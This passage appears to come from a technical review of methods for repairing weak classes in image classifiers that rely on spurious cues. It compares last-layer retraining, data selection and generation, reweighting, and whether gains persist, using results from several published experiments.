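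In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues tested reliance on texture across the full thousand classes. They compared retraining the last layer with training the whole network, using stylised images whose original textures had been replaced. Shape bias is the share of images that a classifier labels by shape when shape and texture suggest different classes.

| Part trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
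|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |

When trained on both kinds of image, the new last layer was nearly as accurate as a fully retrained network. When trained on stylised images alone, it reached only 34.0%, against 81.4% for full retraining. A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes, and the network had learned these from ordinary photographs. The accuracies again cover all classes together.

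The scale of the features can also affect which ones a new last layer uses. If a background feature varies ten times as much as a bird feature, it needs only a tenth of the weight to change the logit by the same amount, so its ℓ1 penalty is a tenth as large. Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that they vary equally and are uncorrelated. A developer can whiten features before fitting a new last layer (often called a linear probe) without naming any cue. But whitening doesn't distinguish core features from spurious ones, so if the cue is a faint watermark that barely affects the features, whitening reduces the penalty for using it.

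### Removing concepts from CLIP

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed spurious cues from CLIP without training or labelled images. CLIP turns images and class descriptions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares them. The class embeddings therefore act as the last layer's rows of weights.

Zhao and colleagues split the image embeddings into 50 directions, which they call concepts. They rotated these so that each image depended strongly on only a few, which made the concepts easier to interpret. They then matched the concepts with written descriptions. On Waterbirds, they counted a concept as spurious if its best-matching descriptions shared a background but named different birds. They then rebuilt each image's embedding without the spurious concepts.

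Removing a direction from every image has the same effect as removing it from every class's row of weights. It therefore removes a cue for all classes, including any for which the cue is a core feature, whereas SpuFix edits only the class that misuses it.

| Dataset and measure | Original CLIP | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Rebuilt without spurious concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
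| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| iWildCam, all images | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| iWildCam, mean class accuracy | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

On Waterbirds, where the spurious cue was added deliberately, accuracy on the worst group rose by over 22 points, and average accuracy rose too. On CelebA, where Zhao and colleagues treated eyeglasses as the spurious cue for hair colour, accuracy on the worst group rose by less than a point. Most of that gain appeared when they rebuilt the embeddings from all 50 concepts, before removing any.

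The iWildCam result seems most relevant to weak classes. The dataset has 182 classes of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and the camera's location is a naturally occurring cue. Overall accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%, but mean class accuracy, which counts rare and common animals equally, rose only from 0.2% to 0.6%.

After the repair, CLIP may have chosen one or two common classes more often. With a mean class accuracy of 0.6%, it can have been more than 50% accurate on at most two of the 182 classes. A classifier that gave every photograph the same label would have a similar mean, 0.55%, because it would get one class entirely right and the other 181 entirely wrong. If that one class made up 18.8% of the photographs, the classifier's overall accuracy would also be 18.8%.

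## Can selecting or adding training data repair a weak class?

A developer can also change the training images and retrain the whole network instead of editing only the last layer. If a classifier fails on otters on land, adding more photographs of otters on land would weaken the link between water and the class. The network could also learn features it lacks from these photographs, which is impossible when only the last layer is edited.

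An error slice is a set of images that share a describable property and on which the model fails unusually often. The usual procedure is to find a slice among validation images, describe it, obtain more images that fit the description, retrain, and measure accuracy on images that were not used to find the slice. Separate test images are needed because a search for low accuracy will turn up some slices that are weak only by chance.

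The procedure also needs a control, since extra images tend to help a weak class even when the diagnosis is wrong. Suppose accuracy on otters rises from 45% to 60% after a developer adds 200 photographs of otters on land. If 200 random photographs of otters would have raised it to 55%, choosing the ones on land accounts for only five of the 15 points gained.

### Finding images that resemble the failures

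In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment with such a control. They picked 160 ImageNet classes in which 20 accurate models all failed on at least three of the same test images. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for the class names and collected about 950,000 images. The labels are unreliable because a search result doesn't always show the thing searched for. To keep near-copies of test images out of the training data, they removed any image that was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own training images are.

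Singla and colleagues took the failures from ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images for the same thousand classes, which they divided into two parts. A ResNet-50 misclassified 1,031 images from the 160 classes in the first part. For each of these, they added 46 similar images from the pool to the training data, without needing anyone to identify what the failures had in common. They trained a new ResNet-50 on the enlarged set and tested it on the second part, where the original model had made 719 mistakes.

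Two images count as similar here if a network gives them similar features. Singla and colleagues compared features from several networks, including DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels. In a separate test on photographs labelled by object and setting, DINO's nearest matches shared the object and the setting more often than a ResNet-50's did. This helps when the setting causes the failure. They also required each added image to come from a search for the correct class. Without that rule, the closest matches for a misclassified king snake included pictures without a king snake.

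For the control, they added the same number of random images from the pool, with the same number for each class.

| Images added to ImageNet | The 719 mistakes in the second part | All 1,668 images in the second part | ImageNet test set, 160 classes | ImageNet test set, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 56.89% | 62.89% | 76.47% |
| 47,426 random | 20.17% | 58.81% | 63.91% | 76.37% |
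| 47,426 similar, by ResNet-50 features | 28.09% | 63.31% | 64.57% | 76.70% |
| 47,426 similar, by DINO features | 29.62% | 63.85% | 64.62% | 76.54% |
| The whole pool | 23.09% | 53.84% | 49.22% | 75.07% |

The rise from 0% to 29.62% exaggerates the benefit. The first column contains only the original model's mistakes, so that model scores 0% and almost any retrained model would do better. Retraining also spoils some answers that used to be correct, which can be measured in the second column but not in the first. In the second column, the random images corrected 145 mistakes and spoiled 113 correct answers, a net gain of 32. The images chosen with DINO corrected 213 and spoiled 97, a net gain of 116. Choosing similar images was clearly better than adding random ones, although Singla and colleagues give only one result per method and don't report how much results vary between training runs.

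The choice between random and similar images mattered much less on the ordinary ImageNet test set. Accuracy on the 160 classes rose by 1.0 points with random images and 1.7 points with similar ones. The similar images added about 138 correct answers in these classes, while the other 840 classes together lost about 100.

The choice of feature space made little difference. With DINO's features, 213 mistakes were corrected, compared with 202 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 194 for a second version of DINO. Adding the whole pool did the most damage, presumably because of its wrong labels. It cut accuracy on the 160 classes by almost 14 points, even though Singla and colleagues had given these classes less weight to keep them from dominating training.

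Singla and colleagues repeated the experiment with harder failures, the images that all 20 models got wrong. Of 264 such images in the second part, the model trained on similar images classified 22 correctly, and the model trained on random images classified 8 correctly. On the 160 classes of the ordinary test set, training on similar images gave slightly lower accuracy than training on random ones (63.74% against 63.95%). Some of the harder failures may be due to wrong labels, but the researchers show several that are not.

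The paper plots accuracy for each of the 160 classes but doesn't list the values. Most classes did better with similar images than with random ones, and classes with more images in the pool tended to benefit more. A class with few photographs on the web may therefore gain little from this method.

### Describing failures in words

Training on images similar to the misclassified ones can repair a failure even if nobody understands its cause. A description of the failure is more useful for diagnosis, because a person can judge whether it mentions a spurious cue. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) automates the description with a GPT model that can interpret images.

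The program first shows the model pairs of images from the dataset and asks how they differ. It also asks which properties could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The answers become a list of attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, such as the object's colour, clutter behind it or poor lighting. The program then fixes the allowed values, or tags, for each attribute and has the model tag every image.

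Any combination of tags defines a possible slice, such as white teddy bears that are sitting. Twenty attributes with four tags each already give 72,960 combinations of three tags. HiBug2 starts with single tags and adds one at a time. Adding a tag never increases the number of matching images, so the program can discard a combination with fewer than ten images, along with every longer combination that contains it. For slices with four attributes, this search was about 510 times faster than checking every combination. The program also discards a slice if the model does better on it than on the broader slice it came from, because the extra tag then doesn't help explain the errors.

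Chen, Zhao and Xu tested HiBug2 on a ResNet-18 that distinguishes five ImageNet classes of bear, including teddy bears. They found 1,086 error slices defined by three attributes, counting a slice as an error slice if its accuracy was more than 20 points below the model's overall accuracy. One consisted of white teddy bears that were not holding anything, which the model confused with polar bears. White fur seems to have acted as a cue for polar bears. Another model, BLIP, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture contained something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

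Many of the 1,086 slices overlap, and some are probably noise. If a model is 78% accurate on every kind of image, its accuracy on about 5% of ten-image slices will be more than 20 points lower by chance.

To repair the model, Chen, Zhao and Xu tagged a separate pool of images and added 500 that matched the weakest slices. Averaged over five runs, accuracy on a held-out test set rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images from the same pool raised it to 81.7%, so most of the gain came from having more data, and the diagnosis added 2.2 points. An earlier version of the program, which mostly describes the main object and ignores the background, reached 83.2%. These figures are averages over the five classes, so the weakest class may have gained more or less than the average.

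In a smaller test of effects outside the repaired slice, Chen, Zhao and Xu fine-tuned the ResNet-18 on 20 new images of white, sitting teddy bears, then measured its accuracy on the validation set.

| Validation images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Slices that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Slices that share neither | 82.9% | 79.1% |

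The gain on the target slice is large but measured on few images. The smallest slice that fits both percentages and the program's minimum size has 16 images, which would mean a rise from 8 correct to 14. The same images were used to identify the slice, so its initial score may have been low partly by chance, and part of the gain may be regression to the mean. The 3.8-point loss on unrelated slices suggests that fine-tuning on one kind of image can reduce accuracy on others. Chen, Zhao and Xu attribute the loss to overfitting, and the model may simply have become more likely to predict "teddy bear".

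### Finding slices without tags

A program that relies on tags can miss a property that isn't on its list. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, instead look for groups of failures that lie close together in CLIP's feature space, and leave the description to a person. They connect each validation image to its ten nearest neighbours and then choose the images that maximise

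$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

where l_i is the model's loss on image i, w_i is a weight between 0 and 1 for including the image, q_ij is 1 if image j is among the ten nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise, and λ is a setting. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice to 1% or 5% of the images.

The first sum favours images that the model gets badly wrong, and the second favours images that are neighbours of each other. With λ = 1, adding an isolated image with a loss of 3 raises the total by 3. Adding an image with a loss of 1 raises it by 5 if that image and two already in the slice are all neighbours of each other. The method therefore tends to select a group of images with something in common over a collection of unrelated mistakes.

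Yu and colleagues applied it to the blond class of CelebA, where their ResNet-50 was 76.4% accurate. It found a slice on which the model was only 33.8% accurate, and the sample images they show from that slice are all of men. In general, it finds slices less reliably. In 520 tests where researchers had planted a correlation in CelebA, an average of 47% of its ten top-ranked images belonged to the known slice, compared with 36% for the next-best method.

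They then simulated collecting new data. For the blond class, they moved the validation images labelled as blond men into the training set. For the other class, the slice showed women in old-fashioned-looking pictures. No existing label covered that property, so they added the slice itself. As a control, they added the same number of random validation images. They trained each version three times. They did the same with CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, where the slices corresponded to the angle of the X-ray.

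On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.8% to 59.8% with the chosen images and to 42.4% with random ones. Average accuracy stayed at about 95%. The 17.4-point gap between chosen and random images is much larger than the variation of two to three points between runs.

The gain is surprisingly large for so few new images. The validation set has 3,056 blond faces. If about 6% of them are men, as in the training set, Yu and colleagues added only about 175 blond men to the 1,387 already there. The starting accuracy was also low, since Idrissi and colleagues had reached 79.7% on CelebA's worst group by tuning standard training more carefully.

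If the worst group is blond men and accuracy on blond women did not change, accuracy on the whole blond class rose by only about 1.3 points.

### How much would random data have achieved?

The experiments with a control of equal size separate the benefit of the diagnosis from the benefit of extra data. The last column gives the gain from random images as a share of the gain from chosen images.

| Experiment and measure | Before | With random images | With chosen images | Random gain as a share of chosen gain |
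|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and colleagues, ImageNet-V2, 160 classes | 56.9% | 58.8% | 63.9% | 28% |
| Singla and colleagues, ImageNet, 160 classes | 62.9% | 63.9% | 64.6% | 59% |
| Chen, Zhao and Xu, five bear classes | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.9% | 63% |
| Yu and colleagues, CelebA, worst group | 37.8% | 42.4% | 59.8% | 21% |
| Yu and colleagues, CheXpert, worst group | 40.3% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 33% |

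Chosen images beat random ones in every comparison, with the largest advantage on worst groups and on test images from the same source as the failures. On the two ordinary measures, the ImageNet test set and the bears, random images provided about 60% of the gain, probably because few of those test images belong to the repaired slices.

The controls also differ in strictness. Singla and colleagues matched the number of random images class by class, so their comparison tests only the choice of images within each class. Yu and colleagues drew random images from the whole CelebA validation set, only about 15% of which is blond. Their chosen set therefore contained many more blond faces than the random one, and some of its advantage may come simply from having more blond images. A control with the same number of random blond faces would have better tested whether knowing that the failures were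 men helped. The bear comparison could have the same problem if the weakest slices came mostly from one class.

### Giving existing images more weight

Sometimes the training set already contains the right images, but too few to influence training. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found such images and increased their weight. They studied object detectors, which locate every object in an image, so each slice is a set of image regions rather than whole images.

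Their program generates hypotheses in ordinary language, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", by prompting a language model for reasons a detector might fail and by finding recurring patterns in captions of image regions. It then uses a second model, which can interpret images, to check whether each region fits the hypothesis. A softmax over that model's "yes" and "no" logits gives a matching score between 0 and 1.

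The program keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's errors become more frequent as the matching score rises. It sorts the regions by score, fits a straight line to the errors within a sliding window, and requires the steepest line to have a slope above 0.2. Because the program picks the steepest of many lines, a hypothesis can pass by chance, but a stricter test based on rank correlation performed about equally well.

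Zhang and colleagues compared the program with HiBug2 on 21 kinds of detection error defined by experts. For each kind, they checked the ten regions the program matched most strongly. On average, 73% were correct, compared with 63% for HiBug2. Sentences can express relations that separate tags cannot, such as which of two objects is in front.

They then tried to repair bicycle detection in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. They scored how well the bicycles in COCO's training images matched the hypothesis about partly hidden bicycles, and fine-tuned the detector with a version of group DRO that gave more weight to high-scoring images.

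| Detector | Average precision on bicycles | Average recall on bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Fine-tuned on all bicycle images | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| Fine-tuned with more weight on the slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for only 1.4 of the 6.4 points gained in precision, and results varied little over three runs. This is one of the clearest gains for a single natural class. But the comparison changes the training method as well as the weights, so it doesn't prove that the hypothesis mattered. Giving the same extra weight to random bicycle images would be a better control. The reported repair results also cover only bicycles, and fine-tuning for one class can make a detector worse at finding others.

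The example has little to do with spurious correlations. A bicycle behind its rider is hard to see, whatever cues the detector uses. Extra data or weight can still repair such a class, so a successful repair doesn't prove that there was a misleading cue.

Zhang and colleagues also used their slices to choose existing images for retuning classifiers' last layers. Worst-group accuracy reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 88.2% on CelebA, close to what Deep Feature Reweighting achieved with group labels.

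### Generating the missing images

Photographs without the usual cue can be hard to find, so some researchers make them. Plumb and colleagues edited photographs for their runway repair, and newer work uses diffusion models, which can produce an image from a written description. A developer could request images of an otter in a field or a fireboat with its pumps off.

*On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) notes that generated images often contain artefacts and differ systematically from real photographs, so using them indiscriminately can lower accuracy. If all the otters on land are synthetic and all the otters in water are real, a classifier could even learn the artefacts as a new cue.

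*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) notes that a generator prompted with only a class name may misunderstand the name or produce images in a style unlike that of the real data. Its remedy is to give the generator a real training image of the class along with the name. If the class has a spurious cue, a randomly chosen image could reinforce it. Most otter photographs show water, so the generated ones probably would too. The developer would need to start from the rare images without the cue, or describe a different background in the prompt.

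The quality of generated images also varies by class. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) trained a diffusion model on one set of CIFAR-10 images and used it to generate extra training data for a classifier trained on another set. More synthetic data improved accuracy when the generated images were close to the real ones. The generator reproduced some classes more faithfully than others, which affected the classifier's accuracy on each, although the results for single classes were noisy. Classes that are hard to classify because their images vary so much may also be hard to generate, so synthetic data could fail to improve them.

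*SafeFix* (2025) targets slices with rare attributes in CelebA and a ten-class version of ImageNet. It generates images for the rare attributes, retrains the model, and measures overall accuracy and the failure rate on those slices. One of its baselines generates images from the prompt "A photo of" followed by the class name. Like the random-data control, this baseline separates the benefit of targeting a slice from the benefit of adding more images, which here are generated.

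### Is it cheaper or safer than editing the model?

Changing the data takes more computing than editing the last layer. Singla and colleagues trained each ResNet-50 for 90 passes through the data on eight GPUs, whereas fitting a new last layer takes minutes on one. Finding the images takes little computing by comparison. With 2,048 features per image, they searched a million images in about five seconds, using 7.6 gigabytes of storage.

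The amount of human labour depends on the method. Singla and colleagues needed correctly labelled failures to start from, but nobody had to inspect the 47,426 images they added. HiBug2 replaces human tagging with queries to a GPT model, which take about 30 minutes for 10,000 images when 50 run at once. Yu and colleagues' method requires a person to recognise what the images in a slice have in common, much as NeuroInspect requires someone to judge pictures of features. Collecting the images may then take the most work, especially in medicine, where new X-rays need an expert's diagnosis and must be taken from the right angle.

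Damage to other classes was smaller, relative to the gains, in the one experiment that allows an estimate. In Singla and colleagues' repair, the other classes lost about three correct answers for every four that the target classes gained, while in NeuroInspect they lost about four for every one. The comparison is rough, because Singla and colleagues added tens of thousands of images for 160 classes, while NeuroInspect targeted a single class and added none. When Singla and colleagues added random images instead of chosen ones, the other 840 classes lost about 130 correct answers, slightly more than with the chosen images. Most of the damage therefore probably came from shifting the training data towards the 160 classes, or from ordinary variation between runs.

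## Do the gains last?

A gain measured right after a repair can shrink when someone tests the classifier on new images, trains it further, or uses it at another hospital. Part of the gain may never have been real, because the class with the lowest score tends to have scored low partly by chance, and its score would tend to rise when measured again even without a repair.

### New test images

If a classifier had a true accuracy of exactly 60% on each of 100 classes, its measured accuracies would still differ, because each class has a limited number of test images. The lowest of the 100 would tend to fall about 2.5 standard errors below the average.

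| Test images per class | Standard error | Lowest of the 100 scores | Same class on fresh images | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8.2 points | about 40% | about 60% | 20 points |
| 250 | 3.1 points | about 52% | about 60% | 8 points |

Even without any repair, the class that came last would return to about 60% on fresh images. A different class would then come last with a similarly low score, so worst-class accuracy would not improve. Sweet pea probably has 36 test images and steak has 250, so luck could matter much more for sweet pea.

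Real classes differ in true accuracy, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose the true accuracies average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points. A class that scores 40% on 36 images would then average about 48% on new ones. If the 40% score came from 250 images, the class would average about 42% on new ones.

Researchers usually test a repair on the same images before and after, so some of the bad luck affects both tests. The class's test photographs may be unusually hard, and they will be hard for the retrained model too. The rest of the bad luck comes from the training run, because the random order of the training images affects which borderline photographs a model gets wrong, and this part changes with retraining. If each part caused half of the 20-point shortfall, a retrained model would score about 50% on the same images and 60% on new ones, even if it relied on spurious cues as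 much as before. The rise from 40% to 50% on the same images would then look like a result of the repair.

NeuroInspect retrains only the last layer, so the new model probably makes many of the same borderline mistakes as the old one. Luck may therefore explain less of its gains than the table suggests. Petunia and bread pudding score lowest after the repairs, and their scores are probably a little too low because they are again the lowest of about a hundred.

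### Other cues

Reducing a classifier's reliance on one spurious cue can increase its reliance on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues studied this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), partly using ImageNet's "carton" class. Many of the class's training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. None of its validation photographs do, and a ResNet-50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% over all classes.

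When Li and colleagues put a similar watermark on every validation image, accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. Removing the classifier's reliance on the watermark would probably raise it by less, because adding the watermark also made the classifier more likely to call any image a carton. The average probability it assigned to "carton" across all validation images rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

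The researchers then retrained the last layer on edited images. Most repairs in the table changed one kind of cue. The carton gap is the number of points a watermark adds to accuracy on cartons. The next three columns give the accuracy lost when the test images have a watermark, a replaced texture or a mismatched background.

| Repair | Carton gap | Lost to watermarks | Lost to new textures | Lost to mismatched backgrounds |
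|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermarks added | 14 | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Textures replaced | 36 | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Backgrounds replaced | 36 | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble (all three edits) | 10 | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Each repair reduced the effect of its own cue. The evidence that it strengthened the effects of the other cues is weak, because the carton gap comes from 50 photographs and a rise from 30 to 36 amounts to three of them. The table also doesn't show whether any repair helped the weak class, because Li and colleagues report only the difference. A smaller carton gap could mean more correct answers on cartons without a watermark or fewer on cartons with one.

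Li and colleagues built a dataset, UrbanCars, that gives stronger evidence. Each image shows a car, a background and another object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The two classes are urban cars (sedans and hatchbacks, for example) and country cars (trucks and vans). In training, the background and the object each match the class 95% of the time. Li and colleagues ran group DRO with labels for the background only, then with labels for both the background and the object. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps they report relative to average accuracy.

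| Test images | Standard training | Group DRO, background labels | Group DRO, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues usual | 99.4% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Unusual background | 83.2% | 91.8% | 80.7% |
| Unusual object | 86.5% | 69.1% | 88.0% |
| Both cues unusual | 29.3% | 39.5% | 75.2% |
| Mean of the four | 74.6% | 74.5% | 84.1% |

With background labels alone, accuracy rose by nine points on cars with an unusual background but fell by 17 points on cars beside an unusual object. A developer who checked only the background would have concluded that the repair worked. Accuracy on the hardest images rose by ten points, but mean accuracy across the four groups of images did not change.

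Which spurious cue JTT corrects depends on how long its first model trains. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, a model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the co-occurring object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When Li and colleagues stopped the first model after one pass, JTT reduced the accuracy drop from unusual backgrounds from 15.3 points to 8.1 but increased the drop from unusual objects from 11.2 to 13.3. When they stopped it after two passes, the drop was 23.3 points for unusual backgrounds and 5.3 for unusual objects.

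Cues that a network learns later are also harder for JTT to correct. Joshi and colleagues tested JTT on two versions of SpuCoSun. Its worst-group accuracy was 63.5% when the network learned the cue early and 55.8% when it learned the cue later.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains the trade-off between cues with a linear model of two classes. Each cue adds to the correct class's lead over the other class when it agrees with the correct class, and subtracts the same amount when it disagrees. Suppose a bird's shape contributes 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2. The classifier is right whenever the total is above zero.

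| Image | No repair | Watermark ignored | Background ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Background disagrees | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| Watermark disagrees | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Both cues disagree | −3 | −1 | 1 |

When only the background points to the wrong class, the shape and the watermark together outweigh it by one point. Without the watermark, the classifier gets the image wrong. The lead on the worst images still rises, from −3 to −1, and in this model it can never fall as a repair covers more cues. A repair doesn't have to cover every cue, though. Ignoring the background alone is enough here, because the shape outweighs the watermark.

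Alavi tested the prediction on bird photographs with pasted backgrounds and watermarks, using five training runs. Training against the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark didn't match the bird. Training against the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background didn't match. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with training against the background cue, and to 85.8% with training against the watermark cue. Training against both cues raised it to 98.2%.

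A harsher test used eight artificial cues on pictures of cats and dogs. After training against four of the cues, classifiers lost an average of 42 points of accuracy on images where only the other four disagreed with the class. The work is a single-author preprint, and researchers added most of the cues on purpose, but the effects were in the same direction as those Li and colleagues found.

Both papers offer remedies. Last Layer Ensemble, from Li and colleagues, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit and uses another classifier to weight the layers for each image. On UrbanCars, it cut the accuracy drop on images with two unusual cues from 69.2 points to 5.9, but lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points. Alavi's program searches the classifier's mistakes for cues. On UrbanCars, it raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% with standard training to 94.1% when it could choose from ready-made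 edits for the right cues, and to 72.0% when it had to generate the edits. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy with generated edits was 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% of standard training.

Ready-made edits exist only for known cues, and testing has a similar limit. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers mostly check that a model avoids particular known cues, which doesn't establish that it now relies on core features.

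### Further training

Many repairs give rare images more weight, and this can backfire if training goes on too long. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of balancing classes in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*. Upsampling draws images from every class equally often. Upweighting is another name for class weighting. Subsetting discards images from the larger class until the classes are the same size.

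With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed as training continued and ended no better than without any balancing. The same happened on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfits the smallest group in the smaller class. CelebA has 5.7 times as many non-blond faces as blond ones, so upsampling shows the network each blond face 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. So few of the blond faces are men that the network can memorise their pictures without learning to recognise blond men in general.

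LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA for about three times the standard number of steps, so ordinary training may not reach the full collapse. Stopping early at a well-chosen point also seems to prevent it. Group DRO is also sensitive to stopping time. A ResNet-50 trained with it on CelebA has reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy with early stopping but only 66.3% without it.

Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA but hurt results on Waterbirds. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1 in that dataset, so equalising the classes cuts the training images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. LaBonte and colleagues got better results on Waterbirds by discarding landbirds only until the ratio was 2 to 1, then upsampling the waterbirds.

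These experiments follow a single training run. There is little direct evidence about what happens when a developer repairs a classifier and later fine-tunes it on new photographs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes mitigating shortcuts in networks that are pre-trained and then fine-tuned as an unsolved problem.

A repaired model may start relying on the spurious feature again if it is fine-tuned on new data. If most of the new fireboat photographs show a water jet, using the jet lowers the training loss again. When the repair changed only the last layer, the network still computes the jet feature, so only a few weights would have to change back. A developer who fine-tunes a repaired model should therefore measure the spurious gap again afterward.

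### New places

FMOW, a dataset of satellite images showing 62 kinds of building and land use in five regions, provides one natural test on later data because its test images are several years newer than its training images. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified 31.4% of the test images correctly in its worst region. Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer on validation images, raised this to 41.6%, while group DRO with early stopping reached 33.1%.

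A ten-point gain can evidently last across several years. But the groups in FMOW are regions, and the refit weighted them equally and was not meant to remove a spurious cue. After the refit, the classifier still misclassified more than half of the images in the worst region.

Results on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, are less informative about whether gains last, because Zhao and colleagues' repair of CLIP barely changed mean class accuracy there.

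A new hospital may use different scanners, see different patients and mark its images differently. Li and colleagues cite COVID-19 classifiers that did much worse on X-rays without cues such as hospital tags. Removing one hospital's tags from the training data would not stop a classifier from depending on some other local detail.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether corrections carry over to new sites. They studied models for radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, with chest X-rays from six datasets around the world, and measured how much the models relied on signs of a patient's demographic group. Correcting for those signs could close the accuracy gaps between patient groups on data like the training data, but the models that did best on such data were often not the best at new sites.

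Moving a model to a new site can change its accuracy on one class much more than on another, even if the model was never repaired. The systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found that models lost up to 24% of specificity (accuracy on healthy patients) on outside data, while sensitivity (accuracy on ill patients) stayed above 85% in most outside tests. A change of site can therefore outweigh a repair that adds five or ten points to a weak class.

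### Cues that persist inside the network

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues are gone, but only within the processing of a single image. The finding doesn't rule out repair, because a classifier carries nothing over from one photograph to the next. When it classifies an otter photographed on land, no water remains from earlier photographs to influence the answer.

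Wang and Lu ran each image through a network twice, once as it was and once with a cue, such as the background, edited out. Then they returned to the original image and paused at one layer. At the positions that the cue occupied, they swapped in the internal values from the edited image and let the network finish. They repeated this separately at each layer and measured how much of the cue's effect the swap undid:

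$$W_l = \frac{z - z_l}{z - z'}$$

where z is the logit of the predicted class for the original image, z′ is the logit for the edited image, and z_l is the logit after a swap at layer l.

Suppose editing out the water lowers the "waterbird" logit from 8 to 5. If a swap at an early layer lowers it to 5.5, W is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If a swap at a late layer lowers it only to 7.7, W is 0.3/3, or 0.1. By the late layer, information about the water has spread to other positions, so replacing the values at the water's original position has little effect.

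W fell below a set threshold and stayed there for several layers in a row in 86% to 93% of the image and cue pairs, depending on the dataset and network. The median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu call this evidence lock-in. These results suggest that a correction limited to the cue's position has to come early, but they do not measure whether a retrained classifier stays repaired.

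They also measured how much each model's predictions still differed from its predictions without the cue, which bears more directly on whether repairs last. Lower numbers mean the cue has less remaining influence.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, remaining influence | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
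| Group DRO | 91.0% | 0.64 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| JTT | 88.2% | 0.68 | 65.0% | 0.74 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 89.8% | 0.61 | 66.2% | 0.68 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |

On Waterbirds, the three older repairs raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 15 points but reduced the background's influence by only a quarter to a third. The background still affects the logits, so it could cause errors again where it is stronger or the birds are harder to see. The influence scale warrants some caution, because by Wang and Lu's definition a model with no repair should score exactly 1.

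Evidence Reset predicts the best layer to edit for each image and replaces that layer's values at the cue's position. It needs an outline of the cue in every image, including those it classifies after training. People are unlikely to outline the watermark in each new photograph of a sweet pea.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Most repairs produce many candidate models, one for each setting and checkpoint, and researchers usually choose among them by worst-group accuracy. That requires group labels, which real datasets rarely have. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. They found that choosing by worst-class accuracy worked surprisingly well without group labels.

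LaBonte and colleagues got a similar result. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same class-balancing method as selecting by worst-group accuracy.

This works on Waterbirds because the validation set divides each kind of bird almost equally between land and water, so waterbirds on land make up about half of their class. On CelebA, only about 6% of the blond validation faces are men, so it is more surprising that selecting by worst-class accuracy led to the same choice there. The result may depend on having a few clearly different candidates.

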